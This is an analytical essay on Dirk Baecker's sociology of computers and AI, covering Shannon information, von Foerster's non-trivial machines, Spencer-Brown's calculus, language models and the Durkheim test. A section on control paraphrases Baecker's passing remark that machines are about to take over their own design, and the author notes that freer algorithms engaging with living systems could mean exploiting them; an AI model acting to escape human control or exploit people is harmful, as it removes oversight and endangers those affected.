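In the preface to *Studien*, Baecker writes that the computer "begins to communicate along" (translated) in society, as only people had done before. He was more careful four years later in *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, where he asks what any participant in communication would need, whether human or not. He points out that restricting communication to humans is modern, since earlier societies also counted spirits, gods and animals as partners.

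Baecker begins with the mathematician Claude Shannon, who defined information as the relation between a message and the set of possible messages it was selected from. If eight messages are equally likely, receiving one of them gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Shannon assumes that the engineer knows the eight messages in advance. Baecker drops this assumption and argues that people construct the set of possible messages along with each message.

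This gives Baecker what von Foerster's machine lacked, a way for an answer to change what counts as a possible answer. The child does this by saying that 2 times 3 is "green", and the teacher can go along with it or refuse. But Shannon's formula no longer yields a number, because nobody has fixed how many possible messages there are.

Messages also have to refer to earlier and later messages, and the participants have to notice one another. Here Baecker uses von Foerster's "hermeneutic principle" that the listener determines what somebody has said. He suggests looking for error correction as evidence that communication is taking place. If Ben says "You mean Tuesday" and Anna changes the date, each has shown awareness of the other.

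From this he derived three conditions for participants in communication. They must be independent enough to leave at any moment, self-referential enough to distinguish themselves from the communication, and so complex that others can deal with them only through control in Ashby's sense. "Just about any unit" with these properties qualifies, but Baecker wrote that the time of computers "probably has not yet come". He repeated Luhmann's doubt that computers could handle ignorance as well as knowledge, and suggested that artificial error correction might be a step towards doing so.

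These conditions fit awkwardly with Baecker's historical account. If tribal societies really communicated with gods, it was enough that people addressed the gods and took events as their replies, and the gods didn't have to be independent or complex. So Baecker has two criteria, one about how a society treats something and the other about what that thing can do, and they may give different results for a computer.

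Harth and Lorenz lean towards the first criterion. They hold that Luhmann's followers brought human beings back into his theory by demanding a mind that understands, when in that theory the next communication decides whether understanding has taken place. Their example is an Amazon book recommendation, which somebody has understood by the time the customer presses the order button. But by their own definition a reply has to distinguish information from utterance, and pressing a button does not show that the customer has done so. A customer who grumbles "They only want to sell me things" does make the distinction, but "they" refers to the company rather than the algorithm.

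The same uncertainty affects their other example, AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind that beat one of the best human Go players 4–1 in 2016. Harth and Lorenz think such learning systems are on the way to meeting Baecker's three conditions. But they concede that whether people treat AlphaGo or DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis as the opponent is a separate question. AlphaGo also seems a long way from independence, since it can resign a game but cannot decline to play one.

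They report that by 2016 Baecker included computers in social systems "as a matter of course" (translated). But he is more hesitant in the passages they quote. In one, he says that the concept of a social system *can* include communication with computers. In the other, from the same essay, he says that for now only humans are coupled to communication, and that computers could join them after modern society. This is still the position he held in 2011.

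### An empty place and a second loop

Baecker also borrowed from the more formal side of cybernetics. *Lenin's Void* (Baecker, 2013; first published in 2002) builds on Günther's kenograms, empty signs that mark a place before a value fills it. Baecker thought sociology dealt well with knowing but badly with wanting, and that a theory of management needed both. His "kenogrammar" describes the void that management deals with when it introduces an objective.

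His case is Lenin's party, which turned members into agents who tried to gain positions in other important organisations, supported by a theory and a routine of revolutionary practice. The American sociologist Philip Selznick had called this a "strategy of access". A revolutionary party has nothing as easy to count as Günther's patterns, but part of his idea still applies, namely that a place can matter before anybody has decided what goes into it. For example, a Bolshevik in a railway office holds a useful position even if the party doesn't yet know what it will want from him.

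From von Foerster, Baecker took double closure. Von Foerster described the nervous system as closed in two ways. In one loop, movements change what the senses pick up, and the senses guide the next movements. In the other, nerve activity governs the release of hormones, which change how the synapses pass on signals. The brain thus acts on its signals and also on the rules by which it handles them. In the notation for non-trivial machines, the output function now depends on a second state, w:

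y = f_w(x, z)

Mathematically, this is still a non-trivial machine, as long as w also changes by a fixed rule. Treating z and w together as one state gives two ordinary functions again. If z and w each have two values, the machine has four states instead of two. The second loop lets the observer distinguish a change within the rules from a change of the rules.

That distinction is easy to apply to an organisation such as a shop, which adjusts its orders to its sales and can also change its ordering rule. Baecker published an essay on the double closure of organisations in 1993 and returned to von Foerster's idea in "The N-Closure of the Observer" (2008).

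### The missing entry

In 2018 Baecker published *4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt* ("4.0 or The Gap the Computer Leaves"). *Medienepochen der Gesellschaft* (2024), a teaching chart based on this book and on *Studien*, shows the same four media with the same four surpluses. Only the last form of selection differs. It is Spencer-Brown's calculus of form in the preface to *Studien*, "temporal form" in *Communication with Computers*, "system" by 2011, and complexity in the chart.

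Baecker could look back at the three older societies and see which forms had lasted, but he had to guess for the computer. The changing entry suggests that his scheme gives little guidance on what to guess. Dickel (2022), in *The cybernetic view and its limits*, says a theory of digitalisation should instead reconstruct how a society marks its analogue surroundings digitally, processes them and finally forgets them. Sociologists can study that without knowing what the next society will be like.

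## 2019 to 2026: artificial intelligence as one intelligence among several

After *4.0*, Baecker turned from the computer's place in history to the kind of intelligence it has. *Intelligenz, künstlich und komplex* ("Intelligence, Artificial and Complex", 2019) contains five essays, on subjects from intuition to computer games. The first also appeared in February 2020, as "Wir zählen nicht nur bis eins" ("We Don't Only Count to One"), in *(Un)ergründlich?* (Krenn, Hunt and Parycek, 2020), a volume that followed an October 2018 symposium. Baecker's list of publications gives 2020 as the essay's date and the version in his own book as a reprint, although his book came out first. The essay cites works from 2019, so he finished it after the symposium, about three years before ChatGPT was released.

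"Counting to one" means explaining people in terms of a single system. Biologists do it with the organism, psychologists with consciousness, sociologists with society and computer scientists with the machine. Baecker thinks artificial intelligence has made this harder to sustain. The better people understand what machines do, the less clear it is what they meant by the "human" intelligence they were comparing machines with.

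### Why data are predictable

In his essay, Baecker asks why a machine-learning system predicts better when it has more data, even though more events also mean more possible outcomes, which should make prediction harder. He answers that the data record the behaviour of people, families and companies, who limit their own options because the world is uncertain. Their behaviour therefore already has the order that the algorithm finds.

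Part of the puzzle has a simpler solution, which is that chance deviations partly cancel out in an average. If someone tosses a fair coin n times, the share of heads typically misses one half by about 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses and half a point for 10,000. The share becomes steadier even though nobody has organised the tosses. But the coin also shows where Baecker is right, since no amount of data about past tosses helps predict the next one. An algorithm can predict that a particular woman will take the 8:15 train only because she has a job and a habit.

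He uses this against Chris Anderson of the magazine *Wired*, who claimed in 2008 that enough data would make theory unnecessary. Baecker replies that the algorithms already contain theories. An algorithm that predicts behaviour from people's surroundings, past and goals, as the computer scientist Alex Pentland proposed, rests on an assumption about what people are like. Baecker advises against deciding too quickly whether this makes them rats in a maze, because people can also use their experience and goals to break with a habit or leave a place that doesn't suit them.

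Predictions also change what they predict. If a navigation app warns of a traffic jam on the bridge, drivers take the tunnel and the jam forms there. Baecker uses the word digitalisation for this loop, in which algorithms measure how often people do something and the results change how often they do it.

### Five systems, or six

Baecker divides the human being into several systems, each with its own way of dealing with a complex world. Suppose Anna is late for a job interview and runs up the stairs, while her watch records a pulse of 150.

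| System | What it does, according to Baecker | On the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | Keeps its inner environment steady against disturbances | Speeds up the heart to supply the muscles |
| Brain | Tests expectations against experience and corrects them | Predicts the height of the next step |
| Consciousness | Imagines, by placing finite experiences in endless contexts | Pictures the interviewers' faces |
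| Society | Creates dependence between actors who remain independent | Makes an appointment that either side could cancel |
| Technology | Computes, and tends to do so non-trivially | Turns a sensor signal into the number 150 |
| Culture | Symbolises a unity of meaning in varied events | Makes punctuality a sign of respect |

He hesitates to count culture as a separate system, because values and norms may be part of society. The other systems are "orthogonal", meaning that each needs the others but none can be reduced to another. For example, Anna would not be running without the appointment, but a complete account of her heart would not mention the appointment.

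Günther intended polycontexturality to connect domains without reducing them. Baecker says it is the logic the separate sciences would have needed, and that nobody has used it to study how real systems depend on one another. He doesn't use it much himself: he calls the space in which his systems meet polycontextural, but the essay contains no transjunction and takes its notation from Spencer-Brown.

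### A formula for one datum

Spencer-Brown's calculus has a single sign, the cross, which is a right-angled line drawn over whatever it contains. It separates an inside from an outside, so a pair of brackets can stand in for it. There are two basic rules:

( ) =

(( )) = [blank]

Making the same distinction twice adds nothing, and crossing a boundary and then crossing back returns you to where you started. Brackets can also contain other brackets, which gives deeper and deeper spaces. Written this way, Baecker's formula for a datum D is

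D = (((((D a) b) c) d) e) n

Here a is the organism, b the brain, c society, d the computer and e consciousness. The n stands for the "unmarked state", or whatever nobody has distinguished. It is outside all the brackets as a reminder that every description leaves something out. Baecker explains that the organism is in the deepest space because it sets the most restrictions. Consciousness is in the shallowest space and has the most freedom to determine its own states.

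The D on the right is a re-entry, meaning that the whole form appears again inside itself, much as the calculator's output became its next input. Baecker calls the result an eigenvalue, in von Foerster's sense. When Anna sees the number 150 on her watch and gets nervous, her heart beats faster, so the datum helps produce the next one.

The formula puts dependencies in order, but the order is only an example, since Baecker wants researchers to work it out again for each case. The formula contains no quantities and doesn't predict Anna's pulse or her chances of getting the job. Baecker holds the same position in *Digitalisierung* (2026), which offers a "calculus of the situation" (translated) as a demonstration, though not a proof, that nobody can calculate the social. The book's title has a line through it, which according to the publisher, Suhrkamp, stands for society, "the spanner in the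 works".

Calculating with the formula gives odd results. Suppose each letter is either marked or blank. A mark absorbs whatever stands beside it, so if e is marked, the four letters deeper inside make no difference. The letter for the organism should set the most restrictions, but it has the least influence, because it affects the result in only one of the 32 combinations of the other letters, when all of them are blank.

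If all six letters are blank, the formula shrinks to D = (D). Then D is marked if it is blank and blank if it is marked, so it flips back and forth. Adding culture as a sixth bracket would stop the flipping, but Baecker surely doesn't mean this when he wonders whether culture is a system. He uses the formula as a diagram, and it works better as one. But the signs have only two values, whereas Baecker says the connections they depict require a many-valued logic.

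Baecker discussed the book with researchers in Dresden in February 2021. According to TU Dresden's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Kontext* (2021), Lukas Nehlsen asked whether scholars who write such theories don't first count to one themselves, since they are committed to one perspective. This is a good question for a second-order cybernetician, because Baecker writes in his essay that an observer determines what counts as the datum, yet his formula has no separate letter for that observer. He could reply that the observer is already in the formula as a consciousness or a society, but he would then have to say which.

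At the same workshop, Baecker doubted the "alleged ability" (translated) of algorithms to predict social processes, because the systems involved do not reduce to one another. But forecasting a system does not require reducing it to another. In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker reports that a person's previous behaviour and current contacts together predict about 40% of the variance in that person's behaviour. This is a lot for two predictors (a correlation of about 0.63), although it leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

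### Is a language model trivial?

Baecker cites von Foerster when he remarks that technical systems tend to compute non-trivially. Krenn and colleagues also call machine learning non-trivial in their introduction, on the grounds that nobody can clearly predict the output. Neither text analyses a particular machine in these terms, but von Foerster's two functions are easy to apply to a language model.

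A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. It computes these with its weights, a large set of numbers that it acquires in training. Once training is over and the weights W stay fixed, one function describes the model:

p = f_W(x)

The input x is the whole context, including the conversation so far. The same context always gives the same list of probabilities p, so by von Foerster's definition this is a trivial machine. The wording of the answers may still vary, because the program usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. But chance is not an internal state. (A program that computes each random number from the previous one does have a changing state, and would be non-trivial for that rather silly reason.)

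To a user it looks different. Someone who types "And in winter?" gets an answer about Oslo or about Rome, depending on the previous question. If only the latest message m counts as input, then the conversation so far is an internal state z:

y = f(m, z)

z′ = z followed by m and y

The model's answer y becomes part of the next state, so the machine's own operations change the machine, which makes it non-trivial. Both descriptions are correct, because whether the machine is trivial depends on where an observer draws its boundary.

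A trivial machine of this size is also far from predictable. Von Foerster's trivial machines were predictable because someone could learn their tables. With 50,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 tokens, the table would have to cover 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, a number with 4,699 digits, so nobody could write it out.

A chatbot that saves notes about its user carries a state from one conversation to the next. Retraining changes the model's weights and therefore the rule itself, like the second loop in von Foerster's double closure. Krenn and colleagues distinguish systems that keep learning in use from those that have finished their training. Engineers decide when to retrain the second kind and on what data, so the change comes from outside unless the new data include the model's own earlier answers.

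### From intelligence to control

In the 2020 essay, a system behaves intelligently to the extent that it both solves and reproduces its problem. A meal ends an animal's hunger but keeps the animal alive to be hungry again. A chess program finds good moves but does nothing to bring about another game. A video recommender comes closer, because each video that keeps a viewer watching also supplies data for the next recommendation.

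Baecker then moves from intelligence to control. He uses intelligence in the usual sense to mean a search for the best solution, such as the shortest route. Control relates a system's autonomy to the complexity of its environment. The idea comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a system needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. For example, a thermostat that can only switch on the heating cannot cool a room in a heatwave. Baecker calls control an "integral" of autonomy and complexity, but this is a metaphor, since he gives no function to integrate.

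Citing the historian of technology George Dyson, Baecker writes that much suggests artificial systems have yet to solve this control problem. He means the machine's own problem of acting independently in surroundings it cannot fully calculate, whereas people who work on AI safety usually use the term for the problem of how humans can keep control of a machine. He adds that researchers have not yet formulated the problem for organisms, brains, minds and societies together.

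Baecker says little about what might happen if machines did solve it. Towards the end of the essay, he remarks in passing that they are about to take over their own design from us, then moves on to the riddle of the human being. He expects that the more freely algorithms operate, the more reason they will have to engage with the living, mental and social systems around them. That isn't very reassuring, since engaging with living things can also mean exploiting or killing them. In the opening chapter of *Digitalisierung* he is more concerned with surveillance, through ratings and profiles that influence people without their noticing. He says little about regulation in either text.

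### Computing without distinguishing

Baecker's 2020 essay leaves room for machines to be observers, if an observer is whatever draws a distinction and marks one side. He lists technology alongside life, consciousness and communication as a medium in which cognitive systems form by drawing distinctions. He seemed to say the opposite in *Im physikalischen Register* (2025), his review of *The Eye of the Master*, Matteo Pasquinelli's social history of artificial intelligence. Baecker writes in the review that AI "computes, but it does not distinguish" (translated).

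It is unclear whether this is Pasquinelli's opinion or Baecker's. The passage begins as a summary of Pasquinelli, and Baecker uses the German subjunctive of reported speech to say that AI does not yet organise itself as brains and societies do. He then switches to the indicative to say that a model's vector space, in which it represents things as lists of numbers, does not separate system from environment, though he still cites a page of Pasquinelli. The sentence about computing has no page reference, and its vocabulary of systems that close themselves is Baecker's own, so he is probably speaking for himself there. But his claim is conditional. If distinguishing begins only where it closes a system that forms itself in this way and exposes itself to its environment, then AI does not distinguish.

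This requires more than the usual definition, by which a spam filter should count as an observer because it separates junk from ordinary mail and marks the junk. But the filter does not come into being by sorting mail, and it loses nothing when it makes a mistake. A bacterium, by contrast, keeps itself alive by distinguishing food from poison as it swims towards one and away from the other.

The language model is a harder case because each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next, so its operations connect to its earlier ones. The same is true of the pocket calculator as long as somebody keeps pressing the square-root key, so feeding outputs back as inputs is not enough to make a system that draws its own boundary. Engineers set the maximum length of the language model's context, and the user decides whether the conversation continues.

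In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker is more generous to computers, writing that they are intelligent too, "if differently" (translated). He contrasts the old Enlightenment, which made the human being the sole observer of the world, with a new, ecological one, which discovers that animals, plants, lakes, rivers, forests, cities, seas and winds also observe. Computers are not on this list, but a few sentences later he describes a science of cognition that counts machines as one form of cognition among others. Since he says cognition works through observation, knowledge and decision, this implies that machines observe, though he does not say so outright.

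The list is hard to reconcile with the condition he had set a year earlier. A city may sustain itself through its own operations, but it is hard to see what system a wind closes. If winds still count as observers, there is no good reason to exclude computers, but calling computers observers would then tell us very little about them.

### The Durkheim test

Baecker considers the long-standing comparison of computers with human intelligence misleading. He argues that machines could copy intuition or hesitation once somebody had described it precisely enough, a view close to Günther's. Neural networks don't need the description, since they can learn to recognise faces although nobody has written down how people do it. The statistical prediction to which machines were supposed to be limited turned out to be common in people too, in the brain and in social life. Baecker now adopts the term "alien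 intelligence" because neural networks learn in a way unlike any previously known intelligence.

He therefore sees little value in the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star proposed an alternative, the Durkheim test, named after Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology. Under this test, the question is whether a machine is useful in the work of a community. This suits a follower of Luhmann, because the answer does not depend on whether the machine resembles a mind.

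In the 2025 review, Baecker thought that AI had probably passed the test. He suggested, with the verb in quotation marks, that it "takes part" in communication. His argument draws on Pasquinelli, who traces AI back to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, and to the division of labour in factories. If the machines grew out of social cooperation, the test describes the conditions that allowed people to build them. But on that argument it is hard to see how any machine could fail, since a dishwasher is also useful to a household and a product of the division of labour.

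Usefulness also does not determine who benefits. At the Dresden workshop, Ann-Kathrin Koster had asked Baecker about power, which his formula does not include. The review discusses power at much greater length. It describes a hierarchy that runs from programmers in the rich North to large numbers of workers in the Global South who supply the machines with data, and raises the question of whether this order will last.

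In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker sets a more demanding test, in which a machine has to find its way cooperatively into social systems, including those with people in them. He describes teaching machines social behaviour as a task, and recalls Luhmann's guess that consciousness might prove easier for AI than communication. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot from the 1960s, could keep up a conversation only because it answered every statement with a question.

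A program that writes hospital discharge letters would pass the 2025 version if it saved the doctors time. To pass the 2026 version, it might have to notice that two doctors disagree about a dose and ask them before writing the letter. This is close to the error correction that Baecker suggested in 2011 as evidence of communication. The staff could check for this on the ward without first deciding whether the program is an observer.
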